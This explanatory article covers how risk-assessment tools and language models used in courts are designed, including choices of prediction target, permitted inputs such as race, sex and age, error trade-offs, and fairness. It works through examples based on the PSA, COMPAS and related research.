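# Choices in building AI judicial systems: which data count, which moral norms come first, and how fairness is defined

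## What is an AI judicial system, and what must its builders decide?

An AI judicial system is software that helps a court decide something about a person or a case, or that drafts or proposes the decision. The two main kinds are risk scores and language models. A risk score is a number or category that represents how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges and parole boards consult risk scores when deciding on bail, sentences and release from prison. Judges and court staff use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise documents, research the law and draft text. Risk scores are much older than language models. *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, by the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin (2017), traces them to the parole prediction tools of the 1920s.

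Both families are in use in England and Wales. Assessors there used OASys 9,420 times in one week, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom* (2025). Its risk scores inform decisions on bail, sentencing and the type of prison a person goes to. Judges also have language models on their computers. In guidance revised in April 2025, the judiciary calls these models a useful secondary tool for tasks such as summarising long texts, but advises against using them for legal research and analysis. Judges do not have to disclose this use, though by September 2025 an English judge had done so for a judgment for the first time. The line between permitted and discouraged tasks is debatable, because a summary of witness statements determines which facts the judge reads first, or reads at all. In experiments, researchers have also had language models decide whole cases.

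### Three well-known risk scores

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of the American company Northpointe, now called equivant. It became famous in 2016, when ProPublica journalists argued that its errors fell unfairly on black defendants. According to equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), it is part of a software suite with modules for every stage from pretrial decisions to parole. Its scales run from 1 to 10. For the scale on missed court dates, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) classes 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and justifies the low band by saying that its scores are clearly below average. "Low risk" here means low compared with other people and does not correspond to any fixed probability.

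The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help courts decide whether to release a person before trial. The PSA uses nine facts, mostly about past convictions and missed court dates, which staff take from existing records without interviewing the defendant.

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which dates from 1995, grew out of clinical psychology and requires far more information. It involves an interview, takes 30 to 45 minutes, and covers attitudes, family, relationships and recreation as well as criminal history, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile, *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*. Its publisher, MHS, lists 54 items in *Level of Service Inventory–Revised* and advises buyers to consider a newer version instead.

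Most of these products are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in their research review, *Man and Machine*, that most risk scores in use rest on classical statistics. They found only one real-world application of advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many branching decision trees. Durham Constabulary in England also ran a model of this type, using 34 facts about each arrested person, but stopped in 2021. The typical tool multiplies each recorded fact by a weight and adds up the results. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the COMPAS pretrial scale as "a weighted linear combination of risk factors", including employment status, history of drug abuse and length of time in the neighbourhood.

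This simplicity seems to sacrifice little accuracy. COMPAS involves collecting 137 features about a person, yet Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, matched its accuracy with a simple linear predictor. A plausible reason, offered by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is that advanced methods gain most from rich material such as images, sound and text, whereas a risk score uses a short list of facts.

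### One defendant, step by step

Police have just arrested Daniel, an invented 21-year-old defendant, for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour. Another charge is still pending, and he missed a court date last year. He has no record of violence and has never served time. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that helps courts use the PSA, publishes the full point tables, so we can calculate his scores step by step.

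| Fact about Daniel | Points: missed court date | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 on a scale of 6** | **5 on a scale of 6** | **no violence flag** |

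Long before Daniel's arrest, researchers had to decide whose histories to analyse. They could use only about 750,000 cases, roughly half of those they gathered. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that in the others, the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete. The researchers also had to choose the target, the recorded outcome that the system predicts. The "new arrest" column covers any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons, whether or not a conviction follows.

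The designers then chose nine facts as inputs. Employment, which COMPAS counts, is not among them. The weights began as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of the outcome among people with a given characteristic to the odds among people without it, so a ratio of 3 means that the odds are three times as high. In a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp explains that the ratios were rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool generalise better. Adding the points is a further simplification, because in logistic regression, the statistical method that produced the ratios, separate facts multiply the odds. Daniel's unproven charge adds three points to his score for a new arrest, as many as a misdemeanour conviction, a felony conviction and a violent conviction would add together.

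His seven points give him a score of 5 because the designers put seven and eight points in one band. If he had been 23, he would have had five points and a score of 4. He would have had four points and a score of 3 if the prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week earlier.

So far, nobody has called Daniel high risk. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each local pretrial system must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions of release, before adopting the PSA. Suppose Daniel's county sets its high-risk threshold for new arrests at 5, labels him high risk and recommends weekly visits to a supervising officer. A neighbouring county with a threshold of 6 would recommend releasing him without supervision on the same record.

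The judge then decides, and may depart from the recommendation. Builders must also choose how to present the scores to the judge. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three scores into one, so Daniel's judge sees a fairly high score for new arrests and no violence flag, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

### Two kinds of wrong prediction

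Once a county has a threshold, its labels can be wrong in two ways. Suppose it scores 100 people, labels 30 of them high risk, releases all 100 and waits to see whom the police arrest again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled high risk** | 15 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 30 |
| **Labelled low risk** | 10 (false negatives) | 60 (true negatives) | 70 |
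| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 25 of 100, or 25%. A false positive is a person with a high-risk label and no new arrest. Of the 75 people without a new arrest, 15 are false positives, so the false positive rate is 15/75, or 20%. A false negative is a person with a low-risk label and a new arrest. Of the 25 people with a new arrest, 10 are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10/25, or 40%.

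The denominators are easy to mix up. Half of the people with a high-risk label (15 of 30) have no new arrest, but the false positive rate is 20%, because it divides those 15 by the number of people without a new arrest, not by the number with the label.

Overall accuracy does not show most of this. The labels are correct for 15 + 60 = 75 people. If the county had labelled nobody high risk, it would also have been correct about 75 people, but with no false positives and 25 false negatives. The problem grows as the outcome gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

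Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the county lowered it and labelled 50 people high risk, it might catch 20 of the 25 who are arrested again and wrongly label 30 of the 75 who are not. The false negative rate would fall from 40% to 20%, and the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 40%.

### Is prediction a purely technical matter?

A common intuition is that most of this is a job for statisticians, because a prediction is a factual claim, like a weather forecast. On this view, developers should make predictions as accurate as they can, and legislators and judges can separately settle the policy question of how courts use them. According to Eaglin, advocates of risk scores at sentencing expect them to be more objective and consistent than judges' guesswork.

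Researchers often measure a tool's predictive skill by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that one systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Because the AUC does not depend on a threshold, it appears to measure quality independently of anyone's values.

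Eaglin's central claim is that the separation does not hold. Eaglin writes that design decisions "require normative judgments concerning accuracy, equality, and the purpose of punishment", and developers make them without guidance from the law. Accuracy requires such a judgment because of the two errors in the table above. A false negative may leave a victim and a false positive may take away someone's liberty for no benefit, and no statistic can determine how many false positives to accept to prevent one false negative. Equality is at issue because police arrest black men disproportionately, so a tool built on arrests gives them a smaller chance of a low score. The purpose of punishment matters because a forecast of crime is useful to a court that sentences to prevent crime, but much less useful to one that sentences people according to what they deserve for a past act.

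Eaglin's most persuasive evidence comes from the developers' own documents. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission took its data from four of the state's 67 counties. It drew candidate inputs from existing tools and kept those that its data contained. It then gave every input equal weight, a method from 1928, because this was the most straightforward option. Tool developers now agree that equal and unequal weights predict about equally well. This is a problem for the technical view, because two designs can be equally accurate overall and still rank individual defendants differently, and accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either. Even cleaning the data takes judgment. Eaglin imagines a file in which a 27-year-old has just completed a 100-year sentence for armed robbery. One researcher might read the figure as ten years, another might read it as one, and a third might discard the record.

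The philosopher Justin Biddle (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *On Predicting Recidivism*. Philosophers of science have long discussed inductive risk, which arises because evidence never proves a hypothesis outright. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Epistemic risk extends the idea to the risk of error at any stage of producing knowledge, a definition Pruss (2021) takes from earlier work by Biddle and Kukla. Biddle argues that machine-learning systems are full of such risks because designing them involves trade-offs, and that the systems are therefore value-laden in much the way human decisions are.

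The technical view is still partly right. Once someone has fixed the target, the data and the permitted inputs, which weights predict best is largely an empirical question. Courts can also set the threshold separately from the forecast, as they do with the PSA's local matrix, so Eaglin's complaint about missing guidance applies less to that step of the PSA than to a tool that comes with its cut-offs already set. But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by the outcome its developers chose, using the information they allowed. As Eaglin observes, a tool can have a high AUC and still use information that state law prohibits, or predict rearrest when the jurisdiction's concern is reconviction.

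The steps are harder to separate for language models. A court that asks a chatbot to draft a ruling has no table of points to inspect, and the model often does not predict a single outcome for the defendant. The comparable choices are which text the model is trained on, what instructions a vendor or court writes, and which tasks the court allows.

Pruss raises a more basic objection to the debate over risk scores. Most of the concern about values in these tools has focused on measuring and preventing bias. That focus tacitly assumes that courts should use a score at sentencing if it could be made value-free. A judge who believes that punishment should depend only on past conduct has reason to reject that assumption, because even a perfect forecast of future conduct would be irrelevant to the sentence.

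## What outcome is the system trained to predict?

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime or flee. No database contains either fact. Police record arrests, prosecutors record charges, and courts record convictions and missed hearings. Developers must pick one of these recorded events as the target, and the tool predicts that event even if its name suggests something else.

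Recorded crime differs greatly from the crime that occurs. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, cites FBI figures for 2017 in which arrests cleared only 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences known to police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), by Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, cites a national survey in which victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If both figures for violent crime applied to the same offences, fewer than one violent crime in five would lead to an arrest. This is a rough estimate, because the two sources do not cover exactly the same crimes. Police also sometimes arrest the wrong person.

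### What each target counts and misses

Developers have made different choices. Eaglin documents four of them:

| Tool | Event that counts as reoffending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Any arrest, for a felony or a misdemeanour | About 2 years |
| Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS) | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year |
| Pennsylvania sentencing commission's tool | Rearrest or, for people sentenced to prison, a return there for breaking the terms of release | 3 years |
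| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), from Canada | New criminal charge for a violent offence | 5 years |

The length of the follow-up period matters as much as the event being predicted. A person whose first new arrest comes 18 months after release counts as a reoffender under the COMPAS definition but as a success under the Ohio one. A longer period catches more reoffending, which raises the base rate, but developers then have to wait years for results or rely on old cases.

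**Any rearrest** is the most common target because the data are plentiful and arrive quickly. Ohio's developers also collected data on convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules. They chose arrest largely because following cases further through the courts would have taken longer. This target counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for murder. It also includes people who did nothing, because, as Eaglin points out, an arrest stays in the data even if prosecutors decline to bring a charge or a court later overturns the conviction. Roberts (2018), in a law paper on arrest and guilt, cites an estimate that one-third of arrests lead to dismissal or acquittal.

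Using **conviction** as the outcome excludes most of those unproven cases, but it also misses guilty people whose cases collapse, for example because a witness withdraws. A plea bargain can also turn a violent charge into a conviction for a less serious offense. The VRAG's developers preferred charges to convictions because they thought charges involved less measurement error.

**Violent rearrest** is closer to the harm that courts most want to prevent, but someone has to define violence. Mayson asks whether it includes burglary, a bar fight or drink-driving. The VRAG's developers counted every assault, whether or not anyone made physical contact. They also counted violent acts by people living in institutions if research assistants judged that the acts would have led to charges outside. Violent arrests are also rare, which makes them hard to predict. Pennsylvania's commission concluded that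 it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Mayson praises that decision and argues that developers in this position should not switch to a more common event just because they can predict it.

**A missed court date**, usually called failure to appear, has an advantage over all of these because the court sees it directly, so nobody needs to detect a crime or identify a culprit. But jurisdictions define it with different data, as Mayson notes, and the record does not show whether the defendant fled or forgot. Daniel, the invented defendant from the previous section, would get the same points for the court date he missed last year whether he had left the state or mixed up the day.

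**A technical violation** means breaking a condition of probation or parole, for instance by missing a meeting with a supervising officer, failing a drug test or falling behind on court debts. Much of this conduct is not a crime, and how often it leads to prison depends partly on how strict the officer is.

### Equal offending, unequal arrest

Arrest data that miss many crimes would do less damage if they missed the same share in every group. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people and reoffend at the same rate, but police are more likely to arrest reoffenders in Group A. For simplicity, assume that police never arrest an innocent person.

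| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police arrest | 50% | 30% |
| People with a recorded rearrest | 100 | 60 |
| **True rate of reoffending** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Recorded base rate** | **10%** | **6%** |

A tool that accurately predicts arrest will give Group A an average risk score of 10% and Group B an average of 6%. If a court sets its threshold at 8%, the typical member of Group A will be classified as high risk and the typical member of Group B will not, although both have a one-in-five chance of reoffending. This can happen even if the tool has no data on group membership. If its inputs include past arrests, those records will reflect much of the difference between the groups, because the same unequal policing produced them.

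The score is calibrated for arrest but badly miscalibrated for crime, so people with the same score have different chances of reoffending depending on their group. If 50% of reoffenders in Group A and 30% in Group B are arrested, whatever their score, then a person with a 10% chance of arrest has a 20% chance of reoffending in Group A (0.10 ÷ 0.50) and a 33% chance in Group B (0.10 ÷ 0.30).

Testing against arrest records would not reveal this. A developer would find that about 10% of Group A and 6% of Group B were rearrested, as forecast, and would conclude that the tool works. Anyone who knew the two arrest rates could correct the scores by dividing by them, but in real data nobody knows how many people reoffended without being caught.

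### Mayson's argument: bias in, bias out

Mayson compares all prediction to a mirror because it finds patterns in past data and projects them into the future. If police arrested black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrest will give black people higher scores. The main source of racial disparity is therefore the outcome being predicted. Removing inputs that correlate with race does not solve the problem, because if arrest correlates with race, so will most facts that help to predict it.

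Mayson calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high.

Such a gap can arise in two ways. One is distortion, in which groups offend at similar rates but police catch them at different rates. Marijuana is the standard example, since black and white Americans use it about equally but police have arrested black users far more often. The other is a real difference in how often groups commit a given crime. Mayson attributes these differences to segregation, poverty and unequal opportunity, and rejects the idea that they are innate. Which group has the higher rate also depends on the crime. People in senior financial jobs, who are disproportionately white men, commit most high-stakes financial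 crime, so a court concerned mainly with fraud would see a very different set of people as high risk.

Mayson separates the two explanations because they call for different remedies. If the target is distorted, developers should find a better one, and if none exists, they should stop predicting. If the data reflect real differences in offending, no adjustment to the target will remove the disparity, and Mayson would have courts change how they use the forecast, for example by responding to high risk with support instead of detention.

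As Mayson acknowledges, it is hard to tell which case applies. Suspicion that every crime record is distorted would count against forecasts by judges as well as by software, since a judge who reads a list of past arrests relies on the same policing. Mayson accepts this and would have courts stop forecasting any kind of crime that the records do not capture faithfully. That position is consistent but very demanding, because a bail judge who suspects every record still has to decide that day whether to release or detain someone. The argument is a better case against detaining people on weak forecasts of any kind than for preferring judges to tools.

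### Is violent arrest a fairer measure?

Many researchers reply that the problem is mostly confined to minor crime. Police choose where to look for drugs and which drivers to stop, but they have much less discretion when someone reports a stabbing. Fogliato and colleagues set out the case for treating arrests for violence as a nearly unbiased measure. Victims' descriptions of their attackers roughly match the racial make-up of the people police arrest. Earlier studies also found that police were less likely to arrest black violent offenders than white ones.

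To test this reply, Fogliato and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. For each type of crime, they calculated the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
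| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| **All five** | **56%** | **42%** |

Geography explains much of the gap. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of offenders were black, and 54% of assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults with black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state figure for black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

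The researchers offer two possible reasons why police agencies with more black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers cannot tell from the data which is right. Differences in how agencies record crime may also contribute. If some agencies leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, their arrest rates will look too high.

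In statistical models that controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the effect of the offender's race on arrest varied with the race of the victim. White offenders were generally more likely than black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was black.

These results weaken the claim that arrest data always exaggerate the risk posed by black defendants. A tool trained on assault arrests across Tennessee would probably understate the risk posed by people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are black, and the harm would fall on their potential victims. But the results also cast doubt on violent arrest as a safe target. Arrest follows 62% of aggravated assaults by white offenders and 27% of rapes, so a tool that predicts violent arrest will rate people who are likely to commit rape as lower risk than people who are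 equally likely to commit assault. A tool that predicts any arrest combines these errors with the opposite errors found in drug enforcement, and the net effect in a particular county is hard to guess.

Whether groups differ in how often they offend remains disputed. Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes*, list differences in both involvement in crime and treatment by police as likely contributors to racial disparities. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. This claim is too strong, because victims' descriptions of attackers and people's own reports of drug use provide evidence that does not depend on arrests. But these surveys describe whole populations and do not show which individuals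 in a developer's data reoffended without being caught, so they cannot supply a better outcome for the system to predict.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even if every crime were recorded, a bail tool could learn only from defendants whom judges released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing or commit a crime in the community. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the label, the outcome attached to each past case, exists only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected.

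Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records, releases the 60 who come to court with a relative or a letter from an employer, and detains the other 40. Police rearrest 9 of the 60, or 15%. If 14 of the 40 would also have been rearrested had the judge released them, the true rate for this type of record is 23%, but the data contain only the 15%. Counting the detained people as not rearrested would lower the estimate further, to 9%. A tool built on the 15% figure would recommend release too readily, because it would apply that rate to all 100 people when it held only for the 60 the judge chose using facts missing from the file.

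The error can also be in the opposite direction, or there may be no error. If the 40 stayed in jail only because they could not afford bail, they might be no riskier than the 60. We cannot tell which is true from the data on released people. The PSA's developers could not use cases in which the person had stayed in detention, so the same uncertainty applies to their tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that researchers who test risk scores often give too little attention to how the observed outcomes came about.

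One solution uses differences between judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied New York City, where bail judges are assigned to cases almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release many more than others. Suppose that judges who release 60% of defendants see misconduct in 14% of the people they release, those who release 70% see 16%, and those who release 80% see 18%. Extending this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives 22%, an estimate of the misconduct rate among all defendants, including those whom real judges detained.

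With this method, Arnold and colleagues built algorithms that predicted misconduct more accurately than conventional ones trained only on released defendants. They also removed what they call algorithmic discrimination, which here means treating white and black defendants differently when their potential for misconduct is the same. The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient real judge. It fills in missing outcomes but doesn't change how police and courts record them, so if the recorded outcome is arrest, unequal policing still affects it.

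A tool can also create this problem for later tools. If a court detains everyone the tool labels high risk, later data will contain no outcomes for those people, and nobody will be able to count the false positives.

### When people supply the labels

Police and courts already record arrests and missed hearings, but for other systems, developers have to pay people to create the labels. Suppose a housing tribunal wants software to flag tenants whose dogs break a building's rule against large, aggressive or poorly groomed dogs. The developer could ask people whether each dog in a set of photographs has any of these features, then use a computer to apply the rule. Or the developer could show people the rule and ask whether each dog breaks it, which should logically produce the same answers.

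The results did not match when Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tried both methods in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. For each code, they gathered 2,000 images or short texts and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

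In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a participant reported any of the three features, the researchers counted it as a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition, which gave 40,000 judgments per condition for each code.

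The descriptive method produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features, participants were less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging whether a code had been violated. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. The figure was 63% for meals on which the descriptive labellers often disagreed with each other.

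People who had read the rule may have answered differently because they knew more about the situation. A skirt may seem short for an office but ordinary for a party. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition in which participants learned the context, such as an office or school, before describing features. Their answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistaken accusation, unlike a mistaken description, may harm someone.

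The gap carried over to machine learning models. The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the normative labels as the correct answers. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and had higher false positive rates, so they were harsher than the people whose judgment they were supposed to reproduce. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, the results varied so much between training runs that some differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

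The test treats the normative labels as correct. Someone who thinks rules should apply exactly as written could say the descriptive models were right and the people too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether a decision-maker should settle the facts before reaching a verdict. They note that juries usually don't have to report factual findings before saying "guilty" or "not guilty". The participants were online workers applying invented rules to dogs and lunches, so the size of the gap among judges deciding real cases is unknown.

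The researchers extend their criticism to courts that use predictions of reoffending in bail and sentencing decisions. The parallel is looser there, because a rearrest is an event rather than a participant's description of a photograph, but there is a similar mismatch. If a tool is trained to predict whether the police will arrest someone within two years, its training data contain no examples of good decisions about whether that person should stay in jail. Training on judges' past decisions would supply examples, along with any prejudices that shaped them. Balagopalan and colleagues would rather collect new judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, which they admit costs much more than using existing data.

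## Which facts about a person may the system use?

Once developers have chosen a target, they look for recorded facts that predict it, and they find more than any court would want to use. Eaglin cites a 1996 analysis by Gendreau, Little and Goggin that identified 17 strong predictors of reoffending, including criminal history, age, sex, poverty, family structure, crimes by relatives and race. If developers chose facts only for their predictive value, a tool could raise a person's risk score for being black.

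A fact must also be lawful to use and just to hold against the person. It can meet one requirement and fail the other. A father's prison record may help predict what his son will do, and the law may allow its use, but holding it against the son would be unjust because he did not commit the crime.

| Fact | Does it predict? | Is it lawful in the US? | Is it just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | Yes, and most tools rely on it | Yes | Widely accepted for convictions, less so for unproven arrests |
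| Age | Yes, younger people reoffend more | Usually | Disputed, because youth also reduces blame |
| Sex | Yes, men reoffend more | Disputed | Nobody chooses it, but leaving it out can harm women |
| Employment | Yes, though the PSA does without it | Yes at bail, disputed at sentencing | Partly a choice, but counting it penalises poverty |
| Postcode | COMPAS and the LSI-R count neighbourhood crime | Varies by state | Hard to defend, because it reflects neighbours' conduct and often race |
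| Family background | Yes | Unsettled | Hardest to defend, because it reflects relatives' conduct |

Prior record comes closest to passing all three tests, but it partly measures who gets caught. Eaglin imagines a woman who often shoplifted in high school but has a clean record because the shops, out of respect for her family, never reported her. Developers can also count one event several times. Pennsylvania's draft tool counted arrests and convictions separately, even for the same offence, and arrest history determined almost 40% of the score.

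Employment and education can outweigh a past prison term. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) describes a Missouri scale that runs from −8 (poor) to 7 (good). An unemployed defendant who had dropped out of high school scored three points lower than an employed graduate. Having served time in prison lowered the score by only one point, and the crime being sentenced did not affect it.

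Rules often limit which personal facts judges may consider. Eaglin found no references to such state rules in discussions of how developers built their tools. A tool's score can therefore bring into court a fact that the judge could not have relied on directly.

### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

Some parole boards used race to predict reoffending as late as the 1970s, according to Starr. Modern tools almost always leave race out, but other inputs carry some of the same information.

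Suppose a city has 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants. In every postcode, police rearrest 30% of the black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. A developer deletes race from the data and predicts rearrest from postcode alone.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 800 | 200 |
| White defendants | 200 | 800 |
| Black defendants rearrested | 240 | 60 |
| White defendants rearrested | 40 | 160 |
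| **Risk score for every resident** | **28%** | **22%** |

The average score is 26.8% for black defendants and 23.2% for white defendants. More than a third of the original ten-point gap remains, although the tool has no data on race. Within each racial group, postcode makes no difference to rearrest, so it predicts rearrest here only because it is a proxy for race. The tool also makes new errors about individuals, such as giving a white defendant in Eastside a score of 28% instead of 20% because of the neighbours' race.

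Each further input that correlates with race can restore more of the gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age is one such input, because black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants. Removing every such input would leave the system little to predict with and would discard facts that matter in themselves, such as a recent violent conviction.

Some legislatures therefore regulate results as well as inputs. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that California requires data on the risk levels pretrial tools assign, broken down by race, gender and ZIP code. Illinois bars its statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, socio-economic status or neighbourhood.

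### When leaving out sex harms women

Ignoring a trait can also be unfair. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which probation officers use to decide how much supervision and support a person needs, doesn't use sex as an input. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study of the tool by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp, which covered 14,310 federal offenders. The tool predicted arrest well for both sexes, but men were 1.53 times as likely to be arrested as women with the same score, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Men with a "moderate" score had a 52% chance of arrest, compared with 37% for women.

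This happens because the forecast for each score is an average across men and women. Suppose the average for the moderate band is 48% and officers closely supervise anyone with a risk of 45% or more. They would supervise every woman in the band, although women's actual rate is well below 45%.

Skeem and Lowenkamp had found no such problem with race. In a sample of more than 34,000 offenders, a given PCRA score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for black and white people. An argument for counting sex therefore doesn't necessarily support counting race. The 2016 findings cover one federal tool, and the researchers caution that results may differ for other tools. But *Comparing meters to yards*, a study of 241,596 young people in ten states, also describes tools presented as gender-neutral that often put girls in too high a category.

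The simplest remedy is to ask everyone the same questions but interpret women's scores differently. Ohio has used separate cut-offs for men and women, and COMPAS has a separate version for women. Starr objects to building sex into the score because a fixed adjustment rates every man as riskier than an otherwise identical woman, even for crimes where men may not be more likely to reoffend. For example, medical research suggests that women are more vulnerable to addiction and relapse, so they might be more likely than men to repeat some drug crimes.

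### The puzzle of age

Age is a strong predictor, and tools weight it heavily. Daniel's age adds more to his PSA score for a new arrest than his conviction does. In Missouri, a defendant under 22 scored three points worse than one over 45.

Yet courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, reasoning that young people are less mature and more easily pressured. The US Sentencing Commission's *Youthful Individuals* (2024) announced a broader policy statement on when age may be relevant to a federal sentence.

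Immaturity can justify both a longer sentence and a shorter one, because an impulsive 19-year-old is more likely to offend again but less to blame for having offended. A judge might take six months off the sentence for immaturity, then add six months for a risk score that is high mainly because the defendant is 19. In a New York lawsuit, *Flores v. Stanford*, the plaintiffs allege that the use of COMPAS punishes juvenile offenders for their youth in this way.

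The conflict is less serious at a bail hearing, where the court has not yet decided whether the defendant is guilty and so has no blame to measure. It is most serious when a judge sets a long prison term, because the risk that comes with being young will probably fade before the term ends.

Leaving age out creates another problem, because a 45-year-old has had far more time than a 21-year-old to be convicted. A tool that only counts convictions will treat three spread over 25 years the same as three in the past two years.

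Federal judges now have less specific guidance on age than they did in 2024. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) describes a simplified procedure, in effect since November 2025, that removed the step in which judges considered policy statements on personal characteristics such as age. According to the National Law Review, judges now calculate the recommended range and then turn directly to the general factors Congress has listed.

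### How equal protection law sorts characteristics

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. When a government treats people differently because of a trait, courts demand a justification, and how strong it must be depends on the trait. Nguyen and colleagues describe three levels of scrutiny:

| Level | Examples of traits | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
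| Strict | Race, national origin | The policy is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate | Sex, birth outside marriage | The policy is substantially related to an important interest |
| Rational basis | Age, disability | The policy has a rational connection to a legitimate interest |

Using age easily meets the lowest standard, because preventing crime is a legitimate interest and age helps to predict crime. The system effectively may not use race, and the main dispute is over whether it may use sex.

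Starr argues that using sex at sentencing is almost certainly unconstitutional, even if the statistics are right. The main precedent is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let women buy certain weak alcoholic drinks at a younger age than men. The state showed that police had arrested about 2% of young men for drunk driving and 0.18% of young women. This roughly tenfold difference did not justify the law, because each man was still being treated according to what other men did. In Starr's reading, people have a right to be treated as individuals.

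One might reply that using any risk score means judging people by what others did, even if the score is based only on past convictions. Starr answers that a conviction results from a person's own conduct, and that anyone who commits a crime can face the same consequence. That is a reason to treat convictions differently from sex, but a forecast based on convictions is no more individual than one based on sex.

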